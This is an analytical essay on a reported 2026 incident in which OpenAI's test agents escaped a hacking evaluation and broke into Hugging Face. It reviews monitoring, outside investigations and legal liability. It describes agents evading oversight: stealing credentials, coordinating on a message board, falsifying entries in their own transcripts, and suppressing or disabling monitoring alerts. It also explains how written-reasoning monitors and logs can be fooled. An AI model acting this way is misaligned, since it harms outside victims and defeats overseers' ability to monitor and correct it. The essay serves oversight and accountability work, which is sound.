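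OpenAI's main reply is that Astra is also better aligned, which leaves less for a monitor to catch. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This result is less reassuring because the flags depend on a reviewer. If the reviewer relied partly on the models' written reasoning, a model that wrote down less would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

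A stronger reply is that written reasoning is only one of the signals. An agent that writes nothing about a stolen password still has to make a tool call to use it, and that call will be in its transcript. Classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity don't need written reasoning either. But without a plain statement of intent, staff would find it harder to check whether a classifier's alert was correct.

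If a grading system reads a model's chain of thought during training and penalises bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while continuing to act on them. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore say that automated graders shouldn't see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express. Monitors can still read it, as long as their findings don't become part of the reward.

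### AI reviewers and falsified records

The monitors are AI models too, and they make mistakes. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to help read the July transcripts, spending about $400,000 in computing credits over six days. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, including errors that the researchers didn't catch for some time. They often accepted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but isn't confident that it would have noticed any.

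A live monitor has an easier task than explaining an attack by 700 agents, because it only has to decide whether one agent deserves a person's attention. But a reviewer that readily accepts an agent's point of view may also accept its excuses. A developer can measure this by planting simulated breaches in ordinary traffic and counting how many the monitor finds. The developer can also use a different model as the reviewer. People can't read everything instead, because many of these transcripts run to millions of tokens.

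Reviewers also depend on accurate transcripts, and some agents in July tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, or about 7%. The false entries were all small, obvious tests, though METR may have missed subtler ones. Nearly all the transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, so the figure doesn't apply to agents in general.

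OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI had supplied the transcripts in which METR found the false entries. The two accounts could both be true if the monitors read a separate record, made somewhere the agents couldn't reach. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and wasn't asked to check it.

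The damage to monitoring may have been small. METR saw no sign that the agents were interested in altering their chains of thought, and the transcripts showed the steps the agents took to set up a false entry.

OpenAI's guidelines recommend write-once storage for transcripts, so that nobody can change them later. But if an agent falsifies an entry as the system records it, the storage will preserve the false version. To catch that, a developer needs a second record of the same action that the agent can't reach. A network log, for example, could show a connection to Hugging Face while the transcript shows the agent doing nothing.

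## The view that developers should be checked from outside

A developer usually controls the second record too. After July, OpenAI held the transcripts, the network logs and the message board's contents, and it decided who else could read them. A developer also chooses what to search for. Anthropic's first search of its own tests missed the January break-in, and nobody outside the company could have noticed the gap.

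Developers have reasons to disclose little, since a breach can bring lawsuits and frighten customers or investors. Sometimes they don't know there is anything to disclose, as when Hugging Face removed the agents a week before OpenAI realised they were its own. California alleges that OpenAI made public only 27 of at least 80 losses of control. That allegation depends on what the state counts as a loss of control, which is an argument for having someone other than the two parties do the counting.

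### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the July attack, in the fullest trial of outside scrutiny so far. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the behaviour.

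OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards of May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreement excluded the extent of the damage, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and repairs. The researchers could therefore describe what the agents were doing on 27 June, but why the on-call staff had let them continue was outside their remit.

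METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

METR's team was originally due to spend two days on site. OpenAI assembled the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, which could easily have missed agents that only talked. After METR described the gaps in its draft reports, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check this larger set, the researchers picked 100 random messages from the board and looked in the set for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity.

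The extra days also let the team correct mistakes. Until the third visit, the team thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the message board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was an agent's name, and usually referred to the agent that was handing out much of the work. If the investigation had lasted only two days, the team would probably have published that error.

### Whether the investigation was independent

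METR had the right to describe the general scope and terms of its work. Beyond that, OpenAI could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR's private report contained over 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty of them, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

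The investigators admit that while drafting they knew a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in next time, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their findings and call the exercise an excellent precedent, because OpenAI let them in while its own inquiry was still going on and kept giving them more data.

Critics think the terms were too narrow for the investigation to be called "independent". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to the six days and the heavy use of AI agents as readers, and concludes that this was "not exactly a complete study". (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) A reader called lumpenspace argued in the online comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* that the agents had learned to coordinate before the agreed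 period began. On this view, METR should have asked for the earlier records and, if OpenAI refused, said so prominently and withdrawn. Another reader added that METR had some leverage because the companies had already announced the investigation.

The criticism is right about training. An OpenAI researcher told the team that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they obeyed messages from strangers, but METR could not follow this up because it was out of scope. The criticism is less fair about the July message board, because agents started the board from scratch within the agreed period and METR had the transcripts of nearly all the agents that used it.

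The public would also have lost a good deal if METR had withdrawn. METR's account of the agents' motives differs from OpenAI's, and it was METR that reported how many transcripts contained falsified entries. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's own report for including essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models. So METR was free enough to contradict the company on the questions it could ask. The terms protected OpenAI mostly by ruling out other questions, several of which were about people's conduct.

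METR once applied a stricter standard to its own work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit, because METR lacked the access for a proper evaluation, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and had no formal assurance that its findings would affect release decisions. The August investigation was much better on publication and somewhat better on access, but the investigators still had no say in what OpenAI did next.

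### The access METR asks for

On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR published what it thought a full investigation needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the main items. The right-hand column shows what the team got.

| What a root-cause investigation needs | What METR had in August |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved, to try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
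| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
| For still more depth, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | Out of scope |

Running the model matters because a transcript records only what an agent did once. Anthropic changed its explanation of its own incidents only after rerunning Mythos 5. METR couldn't rerun the main model from July, and OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use it either.

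A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also sees value in quick, narrow ones that establish basic facts. Later work has filled one of the gaps. In October, according to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. Their work is a useful corrective to OpenAI's own replay of the July attack.

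Developers have a reason to hesitate before giving an assessor broad access, because intruders could then get in through the assessor. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Assessors inside the company

Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. OpenAI also never meant to release the model that did most of the damage, so nobody would have scheduled a pre-release test of it.

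The proposed remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside researcher who works within the company. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such researchers and give them access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

Anthropic has begun to allow outside checks. It has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It has given up the right to block what they publish and can ask them to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other assessors get less. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit,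 for example, makes narrower checks and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo is to send six people for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, including when OpenAI's own staff use them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that Apollo did not give a start date in November.

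These terms are tighter than Anthropic's. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. It can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Under a further condition that Zvi quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes this right to explain its own limits as essential.

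Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who traced the RubyGems flood, objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to widen the arrangement.

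The rule about employees bears directly on what went wrong. In May, an internal team at OpenAI had a finding about the message board that still hadn't reached the company's leaders by July. An assessor who could read staff messages might have come across the finding, or someone on the team might have mentioned it in casual conversation. Under Apollo's terms, such a conversation would have had to wait for OpenAI, and Apollo would have needed OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence to publish the finding.

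OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, one of seven principles reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable for a hole in a sandbox, which other people could exploit. But if assessors find that an agent has taken somebody's passwords, the owner needs to be told at once, even if the public report has to wait.

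Even when outside reviewers get generous access, readers must take a lot on trust. On 5 November METR reported on how fast Anthropic's development was speeding up, after about 11 weeks with internal data. It found that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Only someone with inside access could make that kind of correction, but Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could state it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. In his statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*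 (2026), he also stressed that this review was separate from the embedded evaluators.

### How a victim could trace an agent

Someone harmed by an AI agent may not know which company to contact, and in that case assessors inside the company don't help. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents, including some that would link an agent's actions to the agent and to whoever is responsible for it. One of these is an agent ID, which labels a particular running agent and can include other information, such as who operates it.

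A label is only useful if others can't forge it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, published a general method for signing web requests in 2024, and its Web Bot Auth working group has been adapting it for automated visitors. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests with the general method.

Dunmore, the company whose agent took Tern Weather's archive in the invented example, could create a pair of matching keys, keep one secret and publish the other. Its systems would use the secret key to sign each request the agent sends, and Tern would check the signature against the published key. If the signature matches, Tern knows that the request came from Dunmore and that nobody changed the signed parts on the way. If the request also carries an agent ID, Tern can send Dunmore the ID and the time, and Dunmore can look up which run sent the request.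 Tern would also see a customer's login in a request signed by Dunmore, which should look odd.

This works only if Dunmore still has its logs and someone there reads the message. Researchers connected the RubyGems flood to OpenAI four months after it happened, and a company that deletes its logs after 30 days would no longer have had them. By convention, a website can list its security contact in a small file at a standard address. A developer could publish a similar contact for complaints about its agents and staff it at weekends.

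An agent that has gone outside its scope is much harder to identify by signature, because it may use a route on which nobody adds one. In July, many of the requests to Hugging Face came from someone else's program on Modal, so they would not have carried OpenAI's signature even if OpenAI had perfectly signed all its own outgoing traffic. Hugging Face would still have had to trace the attack back one machine at a time, using the logs of each company along the way.

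Signatures work better when the agent doesn't control them, because an agent that holds the key can leave the signature off or lend the key to another agent. If a gateway at the edge of the developer's network signs everything that leaves, the agent has to get around the gateway to send anything unsigned. That would probably have been enough for cases such as Anthropic's, where agents went out through a connection someone had left open. A smaller benefit is that once most legitimate agents sign their requests, a website can treat unsigned automated traffic with more suspicion, though it still won't know who sent it.

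For now, investigators depend on luck, such as the "oai" that agents happened to put in the names of the RubyGems packages.

### Telling the victim

The Medicare case shows how late notice of an intrusion can come. OpenAI discovered its agent's June intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access and at least ten days after the discovery. The delay probably did little harm because the portal held no personal data, but it could have done more if the agent had stolen passwords.

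OpenAI has reportedly notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. This is consistent with the figure of 27 publicly reported cases, because one case can involve many organisations, and a company may send a notice before it knows whether anything happened. But it suggests that the public list is a poor guide to how many outsiders have had some contact with these agents.

The company now has a framework for disclosing incidents. The most important detail in any such framework is when the time limit for notifying victims begins. If it begins when the developer has confirmed a breach, the developer can investigate slowly and delay the notice without breaking any rule. Starting it when staff first find an outsider's credentials in an agent's files would be better for the victim, who can change a password on suspicion alone. OpenAI's message to Hugging Face on 20 July met that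 standard.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules already deal with incidents at the largest developers, and they treat a break-in that injures nobody very differently.

| Rules | When they apply | Deadline for a report | Does an intrusion without injury count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | Usually not |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Probably as in California |
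| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Duties since August 2025, with EU enforcement powers since August 2026 | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, if it is serious enough |

Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophe also counts, but only if the catastrophe kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. Nothing published about Hugging Face describes harm close to that scale.

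A developer must also report a model that uses deception to get round its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This rule might cover the July agents, because they falsified some records of their actions and ExploitGym was a test of hacking rather than deception. But OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and that a few small trials don't show a greater risk of catastrophe. The flood at RubyGems would be even harder to bring under this rule. New York's amended act closely follows California's, so its shorter deadline would speed up few reports of this kind.

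The EU code asks companies for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is injured, and its examples include cyberattacks. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duty to report serious incidents comes from the EU's AI Act and also binds companies that don't sign. But the Act deals with models on the European market. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never sold the research model that ran most of the agents in the attack.

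California requires large developers to publish how much they used third-party assessors, but it doesn't require them to hire any. The EU code expects developers of the riskiest models to use independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

Under all three sets of rules, the report goes to a public authority, not to the organisation the agent broke into. Ordinary data-breach laws don't fill this gap, because they generally put the duty to notify on whoever was holding the data. After the July break-in, such laws could require Hugging Face to warn its users, but they were not written to require the company whose agents broke in to warn Hugging Face.

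## The view that the developer should pay

A prompt warning from OpenAI might have spared Hugging Face some damage, but Hugging Face would still have faced clean-up costs from a test it had no part in. McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* describes an unlikely coalition that formed after the summer's disclosures and holds that AI companies should be legally responsible for such attacks.

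The first argument for making the developer pay is that it controlled the test. OpenAI trained the models, chose the test, ran it without the usual classifiers and built the sandbox. It could have watched the agents more closely or stopped them, whereas Hugging Face could do nothing until they were on its servers. OpenAI also holds most of the evidence. It expects to earn money from models it develops this way, while Hugging Face stood to gain nothing from the test.

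Hugging Face also could not protect itself by agreement. As an outsider, it did not have a customer's choice to ask for a guarantee or refuse to buy the agent. For this reason, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* objects to making other people "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' experiments.

All this applies most directly to OpenAI's own tests and training runs, where the developer was also the operator, and less directly to cases where a contractor or customer helped run the agent.

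It is less clear that existing law would make OpenAI pay. In California, where the company is based, a victim could try several kinds of civil claim, but each has a gap.

### Negligence

Lawyers expect most civil suits over agent break-ins to depend on negligence, according to The Indian Express. The claimant has to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law compensates.

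California law imposes a general duty to take ordinary care not to injure others, so the argument is likely to be about what OpenAI could have foreseen. The state calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The details were new, but a claimant usually has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. An OpenAI team had noticed agents getting online in May, and responders knew by 5 July that an intruder controlled the package service. The state adds that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which makes it harder for the company to argue that it was surprised.

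The Indian Express points out that after an incident, it is easier to prove that a similar one was foreseeable. A developer whose agents do the same thing in 2027 will therefore have a much weaker excuse.

To decide whether a developer breached its duty of care, a court would ask what a reasonably careful developer would have done. Judges sometimes compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this comparison as B < PL in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Under his formula, it is careless to leave out a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L).

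Suppose, using invented figures, that halting the ExploitGym evaluation on 27 June would have cost OpenAI $2 million in delays and that a breach would have cost outsiders $30 million. If the chance of a breach was 1%, the expected loss was $300,000 and OpenAI could reasonably have carried on. If it was 10%, the expected loss was $3 million and OpenAI should have stopped. The decision should be judged by how likely a breach looked at the time, and by 27 June responders had already found the agents' message board.

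The claimant's best evidence of breach may come from OpenAI. After the attack, the company admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR has told Congress many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. This could help the company, since courts treat common practice as evidence of what is reasonable, but they don't treat it as conclusive. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held that tugboat owners were careless to sail without working radios, although most of the trade did the same.

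Causation depends on which mistake the claimant complains about. If the mistake was the shared login to Artifactory, OpenAI can answer that it withdrew that login from new workloads on 6 July and the agents got out anyway. The claimant has a much stronger case on causation if the mistake was restarting the cyber evaluations on 7 July, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not otherwise have been running.

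OpenAI could also point to other people's mistakes. Users had left Hugging Face tokens in public, and Hugging Face's servers had a flaw that the malicious dataset exploited. In California, this argument normally reduces an award without defeating the claim. If a jury put 20% of the fault on Hugging Face, a loss of $10 million would lead to an award of $8 million.

Other victims may find it hardest to prove whose agents did what. OpenAI has admitted the attack on Hugging Face, but in the RubyGems case it says it couldn't verify the attempt to steal keys.

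### Losses that are only financial

Negligence law mainly protects people and property. Someone who has lost only money usually can't recover it from a careless stranger. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to a huge gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles. The leak drove thousands of people from their homes, and local shops lost their customers. The court refused the shops' negligence claims for lost income, partly because it saw no sensible way to limit such claims once it allowed them.

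Much of Hugging Face's loss, such as staff time and specialists' fees, is of this kind. The company would have a stronger claim if it could show damage to its property and present these expenses as the cost of repairing it.

A computer that an intruder has controlled may look and run as it did before, so a court might not call it damaged. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), Intel sued a former employee who had sent mass emails to its staff, claiming trespass to its computers, which is a different claim from negligence. The California Supreme Court ruled against Intel because the emails had neither damaged the system nor impaired how it worked. The court didn't count the time staff spent on the emails as harm to the computers.

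Hugging Face has a stronger case because the agents altered a private repository and took administrator control of machines that the company then had to rebuild. The flood at RubyGems closed registration for four days, which looks like impairment. But a programmer who couldn't open an account that week, or a Hugging Face user who spent an afternoon replacing tokens as a precaution, would be in much the same position as the shops near Aliso Canyon.

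There is an exception for claimants with a special relationship to the defendant. It mostly covers cases where the defendant's work was meant to affect the claimant, such as when a builder's delays keep a restaurant closed. The exception probably doesn't help Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant ExploitGym to affect it.

I think this is a bigger obstacle for victims of AI agents than foreseeability. An agent that breaks in, reads files and leaves can cost a company a lot without damaging anything.

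### The excuse that AB 316 removes

A developer might accept that it was careless but argue that it isn't responsible for the agent's decision to attack somebody, because that decision was an independent event. Courts sometimes accept this reasoning when a stranger commits a crime that nobody had reason to expect.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes this wording from the statute.

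The law doesn't create a new claim. A victim suing for negligence still has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The Indian Express notes that the defendant can argue that its conduct did not cause the injury or that others share responsibility. The law also allows evidence about what was foreseeable.

That last point may restore part of the old excuse. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, is sued over an agent that took a weather company's archive. Larkfield can't say "the agent did it by itself, so we aren't liable", but it can say "nobody could have expected an agent forecasting ice-cream sales to use a stolen login, so we weren't careless". Both defenses rely on the fact that the agent chose its own method. AB 316 does stop a developer from winning on autonomy alone, which matters most where the developer had plenty of warning.

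### Is a model under test a product?

A company that sells a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. In California, the claimant has to show that the product's manufacture, design or warnings were defective and that the defect caused the injury. Bystanders can claim, as well as buyers, so it wouldn't matter that Hugging Face never bought the agents.

Claimants already use this theory against ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that a woman who says the chatbot fed her stalker's delusions has sued OpenAI for design defect, failure to warn and negligence. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that Florida's suit over harm to ChatGPT users includes strict liability among its ten counts. Courts used to doubt that software was a product, but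 that is changing. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims go ahead against Character.AI, another chatbot company.

Those cases concern something the public could use. California's rule applies to articles that a manufacturer places on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the July attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the rest, was on sale, but the version customers got came with classifiers and without instructions to break into software. OpenAI could say that what attacked Hugging Face was an experiment, and I think it would probably win that argument. But it would be odd for a developer to then face stricter liability for a finished agent with all its safeguards than for an unfinished one without them.

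The rule on financial loss also limits product claims. They cover injury to people and damage to other property, but not lost money by itself.

### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. It treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026.

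A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. The directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

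A victim of an AI break-in would find those powers very useful, but Hugging Face couldn't use them, because only natural persons can claim under the directive. The damage it covers also has to be personal:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for professional purposes.

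If an agent deleted someone's family photographs, the owner might have a claim. If it only copied them, the owner probably wouldn't, because the directive doesn't treat a breach of privacy by itself as damage. A manufacturer also isn't liable for a product it never put on the market or into service, which would most likely rule out claims over a research model that never left the company.

European companies therefore have to rely on each country's ordinary law of fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

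### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already apply strict liability to blasting. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and deploying the most advanced AI models the same way.

The usual American test for an abnormally dangerous activity comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that judges often consult. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. California's courts have used an older but similar list of six factors. Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make such models reliably safe, so some risk remains however hard a developer tries. A negligence claim doesn't cover harm from that remaining risk,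 because the claimant has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken.

The July attack is not the best example for Weil, because so many precautions might have prevented it. In a 1990 case about a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car, a US appeals court refused to apply strict liability because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. OpenAI could argue against strict liability on the same ground. The stronger California's evidence that bad supervision predictably led to the attack, the more the case looks like one of ordinary negligence.

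The later evidence fits Weil's view better, because an agent escaped again in September and even the specialists behind AISI's Zero Energy network made a routing mistake. By 2027 a developer may be able to show that its agents escaped even though it took every known precaution. The victim would then lose a negligence claim and win only under a rule like Weil's.

Two difficulties would remain. The test refers to physical harm, which fits the catastrophes that mainly concern Weil, such as mass deaths, better than it fits stolen passwords. A court would also have to define the activity. "Running AI agents" is something ordinary offices already do. "Testing agents on hacking tasks with their safeguards off" is rare and plainly dangerous, but would leave out the agents that flooded RubyGems, which were filling in spreadsheets.

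No court seems to have classed AI development as abnormally dangerous, and Weil proposes changing how judges apply the test. He also wants larger awards to discourage risks that could cause more harm than any company could pay for. This argument is more about incentives than about who deserves compensation.

### The comparison with an employer

An employer pays for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful and had forbidden the conduct. Applied to AI, this rule would make OpenAI liable for its agents' break-in, just as a nightclub is liable when its bouncer hits a customer.

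California's courts ask whether the wrong was a typical risk of the business, which is broader than asking whether the employee had permission. The rule could therefore cover the agents even if they went far outside the scope of their test. OpenAI had set them to work breaking into software, so it is not very surprising if some of them broke into the wrong software.

The comparison would also make it easier for victims to prove their case. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack largely from evidence on its own side, so it could prove what the agents did without OpenAI's records. It would need those records to prove that OpenAI was careless.

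The employer's rule is hard to apply to AI agents because an agent, unlike an employee, is not a person who can commit a legal wrong. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, from 2006, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. If a drill slips, the court asks whether the person holding it was careless, and treating OpenAI's agents the same way leads back to negligence. A judge could extend the employer's rule to AI, but that would be close to creating strict liability under another name. AB 316 doesn't extend the rule, because it bars an excuse without treating the agents' acts as the company's own.

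### Public nuisance

In California, a public nuisance is something that affects a community or a considerable number of people at once. The usual examples are blocked roads and polluted rivers. The interference has to be substantial and unreasonable, so a court weighs the harm against the social value of the activity. A public authority can sue without having lost anything, but a private victim must have suffered a special injury, different from everyone else's. Hugging Face probably suffered such an injury.

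California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state has to show that break-ins at particular organisations affect the public at large, so it relies heavily on the risk of further harm. It claims that any product or service that depends on a computer system or the internet could be next, and mentions power grids and hospitals.

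California has won an ambitious nuisance case before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. But that paint was already on the walls, while most of the harm in the OpenAI case hasn't happened. The company also says it has strengthened its safeguards since July.

According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report to show that the danger continues. The report said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The state's strongest fact may be the flood at RubyGems, which shut out every would-be new user and so affected "a considerable number of people" in the ordinary sense of the phrase.

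### The two California suits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in September, and the state sued in November. These are the two main suits, both in San Francisco Superior Court, and neither plaintiff is a company that was hacked.

| | LASST | State of California |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 29 September 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Claims | Unfair competition, based partly on the state's computer-access law | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
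| Remedies sought | Orders against unauthorised access and unfair practices | Orders to change practices and abate the nuisance, return of money or property, surrender of profits, civil penalties |
| OpenAI's answer | The suit is "completely without merit" | The state appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major lab has |
| Early December 2026 | No ruling reported | No ruling reported |

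California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Unlawful" practices include those that break another law, so a claimant can rely on a statute it couldn't sue under directly. LASST needs this because California's computer-access law gives the right to sue to owners and lessees of the affected computers and data. It alleges that people at OpenAI caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). This raises the question of whose knowledge counts when an agent does the hacking.

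LASST also says that OpenAI disabled its cyber safeguards and then failed to supervise the agents closely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Lotz reports that OpenAI had joined other technology companies in a letter urging organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority, and that LASST accuses it of pushing the costs of its own unsafe decisions onto everybody else.

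LASST may not have standing, meaning the right to bring the case. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private claimant must have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert resources "to educate regulators, civil society, and the public" about the attack, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. The court required the spending to serve the group's existing mission and didn't count the costs of preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI can reply that explaining AI incidents to regulators is part of LASST's normal work. I expect a serious dispute over standing before any court considers what happened in July.

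The orders LASST wants may also be narrower than they sound. One would bar OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without permission. OpenAI says it didn't know where its agents were in July, so an accidental repeat might not break that order. The order LASST requests against unfair practices could do more, since it might cover how OpenAI sets up and supervises its tests.

The state doesn't have to show a loss of its own. It alleges that OpenAI told the public its testing was tightly controlled while breaking its internal policies. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than published material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri says OpenAI has worked constructively with the attorney general's office, and points to the reports the company has published and the safeguards it has added.

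Some of the state's account is open to challenge. The state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own responders found Hugging Face's credentials on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

The penalties are $2,500 for each violation, against each of the two named defendants, so the total depends on what counts as one violation. It would be $400,000 if a court counted each of the 80 reported losses of control, $3.5 million if it counted each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, and $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 recorded actions. None of these counts comes from the complaint, and a loss of control isn't necessarily a violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, having to surrender profits and change its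 practices would probably matter more than the penalties.

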